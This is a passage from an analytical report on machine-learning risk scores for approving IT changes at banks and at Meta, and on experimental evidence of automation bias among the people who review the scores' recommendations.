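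SENTRY replaces the questionnaire with an XGBoost model that has 28 inputs. Most are facts from the bank's own records, such as how important an application is, how many others depend on it, and how many incidents it has had. One input comes from the text of the request. The software searches past changes in two ways, by meaning and by exact words, so a "database schema migration" can match a "table restructuring" and an unusual application name can match itself. It takes the 100 closest matches, and each match that caused an incident adds to the score:

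(0.4 / (60 + rank by meaning) + 0.6 / (60 + rank by words)) × points for the incident's severity

A past change that ranks first in both searches counts about two and a half times as much as one that ranks hundredth in both. Matches that caused no incident add nothing. The approver gets a single number for how closely the new change resembles past failures, which is easier to question than a language model's verdict. Arulpragasam and colleagues rejected language models for the scoring because the same request could get a different score an hour later, which an auditor could not accept. But a dangerous change unlike anything the bank has done before may have few failed changes among its matches, so this input to the score will tend to be low.

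In the test, SENTRY flagged 40 of 203 changes as medium or high risk, and 22 of those 40 had caused major incidents, a precision of 55%. It rated another 13 harmful changes as low risk, so its recall was 63%. Its AUC was 0.87. Arulpragasam and colleagues report that the questionnaire caught only about 20% of harmful changes. They also report 85% accuracy for SENTRY, but a program that never flagged any change would have been 83% accurate on the same 203 changes.

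SENTRY's results are much better than ING's, but the test was easier. Harmful changes made up 17% of the test set, because the researchers kept every known harmful change and sampled the harmless ones to get a ratio of about one to four. SENTRY wrongly flagged 18 of the 168 harmless changes, or 11%. Precision falls when harmful changes are rarer, so with the same error rates and ING's 2.4% base rate, SENTRY's precision would be about 0.13.

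At the Royal Bank of Canada, the share of flagged changes that are harmful could be even lower. The training data contain about 183 changes that caused major incidents between January 2021 and June 2026. Arulpragasam and colleagues write that financial institutions handle hundreds of thousands of changes a year. If this bank handled only 100,000 a year, about one in 3,000 changes would be harmful, and about one in 500 flagged changes. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because some of the harmless changes in the test had been linked to minor incidents and were probably harder than everyday changes to distinguish from harmful ones.

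The 63% is also imprecise because the test included only 35 harmful changes. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 77%. The training and test data were not split by time, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was tested on. The text search looks only at earlier changes, but the paper describes no such limit for the other inputs, which the software collected from live systems. If the count of an application's recent incidents included the one caused by the tested change, the model had information that an approver would not have when making the decision.

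The comparison with the questionnaire is also incomplete because the paper doesn't report how many changes the questionnaire flagged. SENTRY flagged a fifth of the test set. A method that flags very few changes will catch few harmful ones, even if most of its warnings are right, so readers can't tell how much of SENTRY's advantage comes from better ranking and how much from flagging more changes. The questionnaire's 20% figure does support the complaint that a "low" answer on the form is weak evidence of safety.

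### Meta's tests with a fixed share of changes held back

Abreu and colleagues at Meta avoided that problem by comparing models at the same number of alarms. They measured the share of severe incidents each model would have caught if the company had held back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes, the levels its code-freeze gate uses. They trained the models on changes from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested them on 181,052 changes from July to early October 2023. Only 305 of the test changes, or 0.17%, had caused a severe incident. The researchers adjusted the mix of harmful and harmless changes in the training data but not in the test data.

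| Model in Meta's 2023 test data | 5% held back | 10% held back | 50% held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, then in use | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| Language model before fine-tuning | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| Same language model after fine-tuning | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Holding back 5%, 10% or 50% of changes at random would catch the same percentage of incidents, so all three did better than chance. The language model had already been trained on Meta's code and past changes, but it did worse than the simpler regression until it was fine-tuned on past changes labeled by whether they had caused a severe incident. A larger model trained on Meta's code but not its past changes caught 35.7% of incidents when 10% of changes were held back, after the same fine-tuning, so the earlier training on past changes seems to have mattered more than size.

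The gain also held in a second part of the company, whose changes the model had not been trained on. By holding back 10% of changes, the fine-tuned model would have caught 39.4% of the 160 severe incidents there, compared with 26.3% for that organisation's own regression model.

Even so, most alarms were false. Holding back 10% of the test changes meant stopping about 18,100, of which about 129, or roughly one in 140, would have caused a severe incident. This may be acceptable for a gate that delays changes for a few days, but it would be hard to sustain if a person had to investigate every stopped change.

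These results are dated, because the language models tested derive from a 2023 version of Llama and Meta has kept developing the score. In their account of RADAR, Adams and colleagues explain what the current score is optimised for with the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause production incidents. Achieving this would be a clear improvement on 42.3%, but they give the figure only as an illustration and report no test set or period for it.

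### An illustration with 10,000 changes

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 changes and 240 of them are harmful, the same share as at ING. It flags the riskiest 1,000 using a score that performs as well as the one in Meta's example. The score catches 144 of the harmful changes (60%), and the other 96 are among the 9,000 changes it labels low risk.

Figures combined from ING and Meta don't accurately describe either company, because the two count different failures. ING counts incidents in its top two priority levels across all kinds of IT, while Meta counts severe failures caused by code, which are much rarer. A score that identifies 60% of one kind may identify a smaller share of the other.

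With those assumptions, 856 of the 1,000 flagged changes are harmless, so about six warnings in seven are false alarms. The low-risk label is informative, since about 1.1% of the changes with that label are harmful, compared with 2.4% of all changes. But an approver who treats every low-risk change as safe will be wrong 96 times. Whether a person would find any of those 96 harmful changes depends on how people check work that a machine has already cleared.

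The number of missed changes depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Catch rate when flagging 1,000 of 10,000 changes | Harmful changes flagged | Harmful changes labelled low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots (10%) | 24 | 216 |
| XGBoost at ING, estimated (20%) | 48 | 192 |
| Meta's regression, 2023 data (27.9%) | 67 | 173 |
| Meta's fine-tuned language model, 2023 data (42.3%) | 102 | 138 |
| Meta's example of 2026 (60%) | 144 | 96 |

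An organisation could leave fewer harmful changes in the low-risk group by flagging more changes. At Meta's 50% level, the fine-tuned model would catch 88.5% of the 240 harmful changes and miss about 28, but someone would have to deal with 5,000 flagged changes.

### Missing links, drift and the effect of the score itself

All these figures depend on records of which change caused which incident, and at many organisations those records are poor. In *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes* (2024), Kapel, Cruz and colleagues found that few incident tickets at ING named the change responsible. Engineers enter the link by hand, usually under pressure to restore the service. The researchers tried to fill the gaps with software that matches incidents to earlier changes. It did well on links that people had already recorded, but engineers who checked its suggestions for unlinked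 tickets found more of them wrong.

When the records don't link a harmful change to the incident it caused, the change looks harmless. If the model flagged that change, the test counts a correct warning as a false alarm, so real precision may be higher than the reported figure. Missing links can also distort training. A team that conscientiously records its mistakes will appear to cause more incidents than a team that doesn't, so a model trained on such data partly predicts which teams record their mistakes. At ING, the team's name was one of the strongest inputs, and in the 2026 study Kapel and colleagues acknowledge that a team may look risky because it reports more faults or handles harder work.

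Meta has better records because it reviews its outages, but Adams and colleagues note that the cause can be hard to identify when several changes are made close together.

A model that was accurate on old changes can also become less accurate over time, because systems, teams and ways of working change and the patterns it learned become less useful. This problem is known as drift. Kapel and colleagues tried to limit it by retraining their model every day in a simulation of live use, but the model's weighted recall still fluctuated. SENTRY was trained on a fixed snapshot of data, and staff have to update its collection of past changes by hand. Abreu and colleagues warn that their models may get worse with time. A model trained on human programmers' mistakes may also be less accurate on the code that AI agents now write at Meta.

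None of these tests measured how approvers decide when they are shown the score. "Caught" means only that a harmful change was in the flagged group. Someone would still have to find the fault, and at ING's precision only one in 20 to 50 flagged changes would be harmful. Kapel and colleagues expect this to cause alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because so many are false. They recommend ranking changes by score, so that experts concentrate on the riskiest ones and low-risk changes go through automatically.

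The model learned from ING's records, where every change had been through the bank's approval process. Some of these changes were probably harmless because a reviewer had asked for another test or a better rollback plan. The model learned that changes of this kind rarely fail when people check them. If the bank stops checking changes that get a low score, more of them may fail, and a test on the old records would not reveal this.

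## Why a human check can add less than expected

An approver who reviews changes after a machine has scored them should catch some of the harmful ones the machine missed. The number depends on the approver's catch rate for those particular changes, which can be much lower than their catch rate for harmful changes in general.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose that the organisation stops every harmful change that the score flags. A harmful change then reaches production only if the machine misses it and the person misses it too:

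share of harmful changes that pass = P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given that the machine missed)

In the illustration with 10,000 changes, 96 of the 240 harmful ones carried a low-risk label, so the first term is 0.4. An approver who catches half of those 96 lets 48 through, or 20% of all harmful changes. If the label makes the approver look less closely and the catch rate drops to 10%, about 86 get through, or 36%. Without an approver, 40% would get through, so the approver adds very little.

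An organisation can easily put the wrong number in the second term. It may believe that its approvers find half of all harmful changes and multiply 0.4 by 0.5. That is correct only if the approvers are as good at finding the harmful changes the machine missed as they are at finding the rest.

The approver may also miss faults in flagged changes. The next table shows the results if the approver catches 80% of the 144 flagged harmful changes and approves the other 29.

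| Approver's catch rate on harmful changes labelled low risk | Low-risk label, pass | Flagged, pass | Total that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 29 | 77 |
| 30% | 67 | 29 | 96 |
| 10% | 86 | 29 | 115 |
| 0% | 96 | 29 | 125 |

An approver who had no score and caught half of all 240 harmful changes would let 120 through. If the approver catches 10% of the harmful changes in the low-risk group, the score and the approver together prevent only about five more incidents than the approver alone. If the approver found fewer than about 77% of the flagged harmful changes, adding the score would lead to more incidents, though it might still save a lot of time.

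### Errors that both checks share

Even an approver who never sees the model's score may miss the same risky changes as the model. Suppose a firewall request doesn't mention that a payroll service shares the web application's address. The text gives no sign of the danger to either the model that scores it or the approver who reads it, so both may judge the request sensibly and still be wrong.

Suppose that 120 of the 240 harmful changes have tickets with a clear sign of trouble, and the other 120 have tickets with almost none. The machine flags 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, which gives the same total of 144. The approver, working without the score, catches 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, or half of all harmful changes.

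The 96 harmful changes that the machine misses are now mostly difficult ones, with 12 showing a clear sign and 84 showing none. The approver catches about 10 of the 12 and 17 of the 84, or 28% of the 96. About 70 harmful changes pass both checks, compared with the 48 expected from the simple multiplication. Automation bias is not involved, because the approver never saw the score.

A second check therefore adds more when it uses different information. GSA's scans directly test the machines behind a firewall opening, so they can find a weakness that nobody mentioned on the form. An approver can also get independent information by calling the team that runs the neighbouring system. Rereading the ticket adds less, especially if its text is the model's most influential input, as it is for ING's model.

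### Bainbridge's "impossible task"

Psychologists described the difficulty of supervising a machine long before anyone used machine learning to score changes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial processes such as chemical plants. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but then leave that operator to monitor the automation and handle whatever they couldn't automate.

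Bainbridge's first objection to this arrangement is that people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where very little happens. In laboratory vigilance studies going back to 1950, even highly motivated people could do so for only about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log is a traditional way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A mandatory "reason for approval" box on a change ticket could fail in the same way.

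Bainbridge's other, more fundamental objection applies when an organisation installs a computer because it makes a decision better than a person can, using more factors and more exact criteria. The operator then has no way to check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the original decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree. She concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

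The problem grows over time because people keep their knowledge of a process by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Similarly, an approver who assessed hundreds of firewall rules before AI scoring began may quickly recognise a bad one, but a successor who has handled only flagged requests will have seen few ordinary ones to compare them with.

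Not all of this applies to change approval. An approver usually decides on written requests one at a time and can spend an hour on one, whereas a plant operator watches a continuous process that may need a response within seconds. The half-hour limit applies more directly to setups like Meta's delay before an automated change lands, where a reviewer has to notice a rare bad change among many that need no action. Checking is also more feasible when the approver knows something missing from the model's data, such as that a system has been unstable since last week's repair.

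Bainbridge recommends that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if a faster method exists. She also cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Adding a score to an approval screen can therefore hurt performance even if approvers don't rely on it.

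### Competing tasks and rare faults

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias affects people who use decision aids. They concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. Experts are affected as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions reliably solve the problem, so a training course may not fix careless approvals.

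The design of the aid matters too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) summarises that review as finding that the bias tends to be stronger when the aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis, and when users aren't shown how confident the machine is in each case. By that reasoning, a button marked "Approve (recommended)" should produce more uncritical approvals than a list of similar changes that failed. Reducing an approver's other work may not be enough to prevent the bias, because a later review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the same paper, found it in people with only one task to do.

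Rare faults are also hard to catch because a warning sign is less likely to indicate a real fault when faults are rare. Across all 10,000 changes in the illustration, there are about 41 harmless changes for every harmful one. There are about 93 among those labelled low risk, and only 6 among the flagged ones. Suppose a vague rollback plan is ten times as common in harmful changes as in harmless ones. A change with a vague plan then has a 63% chance of being harmful if it was flagged, but only about a 10% chance if it was labelled low risk.

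An approver who reacts less to a vague plan when the change is low-risk is therefore reasoning correctly, up to a point. Approvers also learn this from experience, because most low-risk changes that looked slightly odd will have turned out fine. But a 10% chance of an outage may still justify a five-minute question to the engineer. The approver's mistake is to ignore weaker clues or stop looking for clues.

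### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

Green (2021) argues that requiring an ineffective human check can do harm. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. These policies depend on people being able to oversee the algorithms effectively, and Green finds that the evidence suggests people can't. The requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable. It gives the public and the agency a false sense of security, and it lets the agency and its supplier avoid accountability by blaming the person who made the final decision.

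The same argument applies to change approval. A firm might refuse to let a poorly tested risk score approve changes by itself, but accept the same score as advice because a manager gives the final approval. If the manager has forty requests to get through, the firm has in effect adopted the automatic approval it would have refused. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green makes a similar point about people who oversee many decisions to ban Gmail accounts on a tight schedule.

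If the firm is going to use the score anyway, a weak check is better than none. An approver who catches 10% of the 96 missed changes still prevents nine or ten incidents. But Green is concerned with the earlier decision to adopt the score. If the firm would not have adopted it without the reassurance of a human approver, the new process should be compared with the old one, and by the figures above the new process may be hardly better.

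Green himself cites evidence that people can sometimes oversee algorithms. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect were more likely to override a risk score when the software had calculated it wrongly. They had information from the callers as well as the score, so they could notice when the two did not fit. This suggests that oversight can work when the person has independent information, but it doesn't show that an approver with only a ticket would do as well.

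To improve the check, Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines", which prompt users to think critically about a recommendation, and "defeaters", which explicitly warn that the system may be unreliable in the case at hand. They recommend these for tasks without severe time pressure. Green's proposal allows such measures, but would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works before adopting it. The public would then review and approve the justification through a democratic process.

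A private company has no obvious equivalent of that public vote for its firewall changes. It can still do what the first stage requires and test whether its approvers catch the score's mistakes before it counts their review as a safeguard.

### When following the score makes sense

An approver who nearly always agrees with the machine may be using time well. At the Royal Bank of Canada, a manual review takes ten minutes on average. At that pace, reviewing all 9,000 low-risk changes in the illustration would take 1,500 hours. If the approver caught half of the 96 harmful ones, each catch would take about 31 hours of work. At the 28% rate from the example of shared errors, each would take about 57 hours. Reviewing the 1,000 flagged changes and finding 80% of the harmful ones would take less than an hour and a half per catch.

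A check is worth making when

chance of harm × chance of catching it × cost of the incident > cost of the check

For a low-risk change with a 1.1% chance of harm, an approver who catches half of harmful changes should spend the ten minutes only if an incident would do damage equivalent to more than about 31 hours of work. A payment system outage would do far more damage, but a broken page on an internal website might do less. The sensible amount of checking therefore depends on the possible damage as well as the score.

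High agreement with the score, like a board's high approval rate, is weak evidence of how carefully approvers review changes. An approver who caught all 96 harmful changes and approved everything else would agree with the low-risk label 98.9% of the time, compared with 100% for one who approved every change without opening a request.

Approvers can also have their own reasons to follow the machine, even when doing so does not serve the organisation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that software for predicting reoffending was particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, because the judges and lawyers did not trust the software too much. An approver is in a similar position if she can accept a low-risk score with one click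 but has to write a justification for overruling it. Accepting the score also lets her say after an outage that she followed it.

### What is wrong with deferring to a reliable machine

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational, particularly when it clearly outperforms people on a task they can't check in a reasonable time. They object to deference despite contrary evidence, and they divide automation bias into two forms according to what the person did with that evidence.

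In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine's recommendation without checking the available evidence. For example, an approver sees a "low risk" score and never opens the attachment showing that the firewall rule exposes a database. In strong automation bias, the approver opens the attachment, sees the problem, and approves the change anyway because the score is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence when the stakes are high. The strong form is an unjustified transfer of authority from the person to the machine.

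Evidence counts as within reach only if someone with the approver's expertise could, with reasonable effort, recognise that it contradicts the AI's recommendation. A contradiction buried in a 300-page log does not qualify, nor does one the approver had no time to look for. By this definition, the manager with forty requests on a Friday afternoon may not be showing automation bias, and the fault could lie with whoever assigned her that many.

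A sceptic can doubt that the strong form exists, because people who abandon their own judgement for the machine's may simply have had little confidence in their own, and trusting a source with a better record is then rational. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with the case of a loan officer who thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. A scoring system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contain too few people with such incomes, but follows the score because the system has generally been accurate.

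The officer's low confidence does not justify the decision, because he had a specific reason to trust the system less in this case. The relevant figure is the system's accuracy for applicants like this one, not its overall accuracy. Change approvers face the same problem when they use a score based on past changes to assess a type of change that the organisation has rarely made.

Jovchevski and colleagues are less convincing when they judge bias partly by whether the decision turned out to be wrong. Loan officers sometimes approve a loan that fails even though they were careful, and often get a good result by luck when they were careless. It would be fairer to judge the loan officer, or the change approver, by what they knew when they decided.

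They also argue that a system's usual reliability cannot by itself justify an individual decision in which fundamental human interests are at stake. The person is kept in the process to weigh the facts of the case, and a general record of reliability cannot replace that judgment. They develop this point from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it is based on the dignity of the people who might be killed. Few IT changes have stakes close to those, although a change to a hospital's prescription system might.

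When an organisation reviews an ordinary change, it already has the score. It pays an approver to consider evidence the score may not reflect, so an approver who sets that evidence aside because of the score's track record adds nothing.

An approver need not lose trust in a generally good system over a single error. Jovchevski and colleagues say that trust becomes suspect when errors recur and the person keeps deferring. But approvers can adjust only if they learn about the errors. Where incident tickets rarely identify the change responsible, as at ING, an approver may never hear that a change she approved caused an outage.

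### How to tell justified reliance from bias

Agreement rates can't distinguish sensible reliance from bias, so an organisation has to look at cases where the machine was wrong. It could collect past changes that the score wrongly labelled low risk, mix them with harmless ones, and give them to two groups of approvers, only one of which would see the label.

Suppose approvers who don't see the label catch 28% of the harmful changes and those who see it catch 10%. The label's effect is the difference of 18 percentage points. Approvers miss the other 72% even without the label, so telling them to be more sceptical of it would not help with those changes. Catching them would take better information or a different kind of test. A record of whether each approver opened the contrary evidence would help separate the weak form of bias from the strong one.

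The test also needs cases where the machine was right, because an approver who distrusted every recommendation would do well on the machine's mistakes but badly on everything else. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and others in which pathologists replaced their own assessment with the machine's 67 times, which improved their accuracy in 29 cases and reduced it in 38. Either count alone would have given a misleading picture of the advice's effect.

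Whether a measured effect is acceptable then depends on what the organisation gets in return. In the illustration, a fall from 28% to 10% means about 17 more incidents from the 96 missed changes. If the label saved approvers 1,000 of their 1,500 hours, it would break even if each extra incident took about 60 hours of work. A firm could reasonably accept that trade for its internal websites but refuse it for systems that handle customer payments.

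## Experiments on people given wrong machine advice

Measuring how a wrong risk label affects approvers requires showing it to them and counting how many accept it. Researchers have run such tests mostly on other people, including online workers reading emissions tables, teachers marking schoolwork, pathologists examining tissue and army cadets identifying aircraft. The researchers knew the right answer in each case, so they could measure how much wrong advice affected people's accuracy. None of these participants was approving an IT change, so the results are a guide to how the effect works but only a rough guide to its size among change approvers.

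### How often people accept a wrong answer

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 Americans, recruited through a website for paid research, to check claims about companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables of emissions from company reports. Each table came with a claim, for example that the company's 2020 emissions in one category were 533 tonnes "according to the AI", which the participant marked correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the claims themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar tables, so they controlled what was wrong and where.

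The results cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong claim. According to the 2025 preprint by Beck and colleagues, participants judged about two thirds of the seven correctly, and how many errors they caught depended on the type:

- They caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as one with two digits confused.
- They caught about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or the wrong category.
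- They caught 31% of figures that broke a rule about which emissions count, although the rules stood at the bottom of every screen.

If the four wrong claims were a mistyped figure, a wrong year, a wrong category and a broken rule, participants let through about a third of the errors. Only 21% accepted a correct claim that they had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognise as correct.

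In a firewall request, a mistyped port number would be like the first type of error. A correctly typed rule that breaks the organisation's policy on what may be exposed to the internet would be like the third, and an approver who doesn't know the policy could miss the problem even after studying the rule for some time.

These misses cannot all be attributed to automation bias. Some participants might have got the difficult tables wrong even without a suggestion, and nobody in the experiment read them without one. Participants spent about as long on wrong claims as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so wrong claims did not generally slow them down.

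An aircraft identification experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the advice, because participants gave their own answer first. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Chance determined whether the recommendation was right.

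On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Both figures are estimates adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

Because there were only two possible answers, wrong advice could overturn only right ones. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance. If those scores carried over, wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer, so part of the public's switching was probably sensible.

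Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of their training in AI and in high-stakes decisions, but say they can't prove it. The two groups also differed in nationality and in the share of women, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

### How much of the error comes from the machine

People also follow wrong advice from colleagues. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether they follow it more when it comes from a machine. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers one pupil's exercise, already marked 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the pupil had four of five answers right and deserved 8, while in the lenient version, the pupil had only one right and deserved 2. The teachers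 had a list showing which answers were right, so they could check the mark with quick arithmetic.

A teacher who left the 5 in place would be three points off. In the harsh version, teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark were off by 1.39 points on average, and those who thought an algorithm had given it were off by 1.59, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After statistical adjustment, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, which is the figure in their summary. In the lenient version, the label made no reliable difference.

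So most of the gap appeared regardless of who had supposedly suggested the mark. Not all of it can be attributed to the suggested mark either, because no group marked the exercise without one, and some teachers may have disagreed that four right answers out of five earn an 8.

The teachers rated the algorithm below a human colleague for ability, fairness and responsibility, yet corrected its harsh mark less than a colleague's. Those who rated it higher for ability and responsibility tended to stay closer to its mark, and Goulas and colleagues estimate that these two ratings account for more than half of the effect. But the teachers gave the ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have been justifying their marks.

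A harsh mark is like a high-risk label on a safe change, and a lenient mark is like a low-risk label on a dangerous one. If the result carried over directly, approvers would defer to a machine more than to a colleague only when its advice was too cautious, which would delay safe changes without letting more of the dangerous ones through. The analogy is loose, though, because an approver with a long queue saves time by accepting a low-risk label, while a teacher gains nothing by accepting a generous mark.

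In the pathology experiment mentioned earlier for its 67 reversed judgements, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) asked 28 professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without advice. Two weeks later, the same people repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a real AI model that was very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of genetic test needs.

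Wrong advice overturned a right answer in 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (about 7%), moving the estimate to the wrong side of the 25% line. The AI moved 29 estimates to the correct side. The average distance from the true percentage still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. For an approver, who has to say yes or no, the reversed decisions probably matter more than the average error.

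Nobody needs to trust a machine blindly for this to happen. Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimate as a mixture of the pathologist's own estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, with a weight of 0.44:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The full model also has a constant, which is omitted here. A pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%, above the 25% threshold. Averaging the two estimates would turn a correct answer of "below 25%" into an error in this case, although averaging is often a good policy.

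Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Reversals were equally frequent with and without it (19 out of 280 in each case), but under time pressure the estimates in those cases were further from the truth, by 27.8 points on average instead of 19.4. The weight on the AI's figure also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48. A countdown is a poor imitation of the pressure from a backlog of change requests. The researchers more or less concede this when they note that pressure in a laboratory comes from the volume of cases.

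The 7% can't be attributed entirely to the AI, because no group estimated the images a second time without it. People asked the same difficult question two weeks apart often give different answers, and near the 25% line a small difference can reverse the result. Some of the 38 reversals and some of the 29 corrections would probably have happened without the AI.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

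The figures are shares of different things, so they are not evidence that pathologists are more careful than the public, or that either group is more careful than people who read emissions tables.

| Experiment | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | About 33% accepted (estimate) | Share of wrong claims |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 3.9% switched to a wrong answer | Share of easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
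| Same cadets | 8.3% (adjusted) | Share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | 9.0% | Share of easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Same public group | 18.2% (adjusted) | Share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% | Share of all assessments made with AI |
| Goulas and colleagues, harsh mark | 1.59 points off, against 1.39 | Average distance from the fair mark |

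Excluding the rounds with right advice roughly doubles the cadets' rate, although the cadets behaved the same way throughout. The pathologists' 7% would also rise. For example, if the AI had been on the wrong side of the line in a quarter of the assessments, the 38 reversals would be 27% of that quarter.

Kahn and colleagues' other headline figure has the same problem. They report that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but in most of those rounds the participants had probably already answered correctly and kept their answer, so the figure probably overstates distrust. The paper counts 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the 519 expected if 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them. The total therefore seems to include every easier round with AI advice, even those where the participant was already right and had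 nothing to change.

The machine was also wrong far more often than a usable risk score would be. It was wrong on four of the seven scored claims about emissions, in about half of its advice on aircraft, and on every mark the teachers saw. In the illustration with 10,000 changes, about one low-risk label in 94 is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An approver using an accurate risk score may therefore miss a larger share of its rare mistakes than the experiments suggest.

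Participants in these experiments, however, had less at stake than an approver who could cause an outage. The online workers earned £1.95 for the checking job, €0.50 went to charity for each survey a teacher completed, and the cadets got a bonus worth 0.1% of a course. No pupil's mark or patient's treatment depended on the answers. An approver has more reason to look carefully, but also has other work waiting. These differences have opposing effects of unknown size, so a laboratory rate can't be converted into one for change approval.

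In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies. They found that the strength of automation bias depends on a combination of factors, including professional expertise, knowledge of AI, and the effort needed to verify the machine's output.

### Professionals doing their own kind of work

Approvers are usually more like the pathologists than the online workers, because assessing changes is part of their job. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked at whether this affects automation bias. Nine of the studies they collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them work unlike their own. Three tested experts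 on a task from their own job and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on realistic tasks.

The survey's arithmetic is slightly off, since five, two and three make ten. The pattern is still suggestive, and Ziadeh and Knoche think many participants had no reason to check the advice. But the studies also differed in other ways. Most of those that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging what is in front of them. Studies of experts also tend to be small, because experts are expensive and busy, and a small study can easily miss a modest effect.

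Another difficulty for the explanation based on motivation is that people in the emissions experiment did no better when offered a bonus. Half of them could win an extra £0.75 by being among the most accurate tenth. Beck and colleagues think that participants may already have been trying their best on a task that was too hard for some of them, or that the bonus may have been too small and too unlikely to affect anyone's effort.

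Expertise doesn't always help either. DHInsights, a trade publication, reports an experiment by Viñas and colleagues in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked in patients already classified by their sensitivity to it. In one version, patients recovered equally often with or without the treatment. The doctors didn't notice that it had no effect, and they were no better than lay people in an earlier study at noticing that the classification was wrong. Among the pathologists, those with more years in the job relied somewhat less on the AI, which would have helped them when it was wrong but hurt them when it was right.

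Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while contextual information about the case did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of what they knew themselves. A change approver makes the second mistake if she reads a ticket, sees that an AI score based on the same text agrees with her, and treats the score as independent confirmation.

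In the earlier illustration, an approver without a score would catch about 27 of the 96 harmful changes labelled low risk. If the wrong label overturns 11% of those 27 correct judgements, the rough figure for the cadets, the approver would miss three more harmful changes. At 35%, the rough figure for the public, the approver would miss nine more. The fall in catch rate assumed earlier, from 28% to 10%, would mean 17 more misses, well above either figure.

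The cadets, however, gave an answer before they saw the advice. An approver typically sees the risk rating as soon as the ticket opens, and may never form a separate judgement. The smaller figures could therefore be too low for ordinary approval screens. The approver misses 69 harmful changes even without the label, and may overlook many of them because they don't understand them, as people did with the emissions rules.

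Approving a change also may not always fall within the approver's expertise. A service manager may know exactly which hours would be worst for an outage and still have no idea whether a database migration is safe, so in judging the migration she is more like the online worker than the pathologist.

### Holding people accountable

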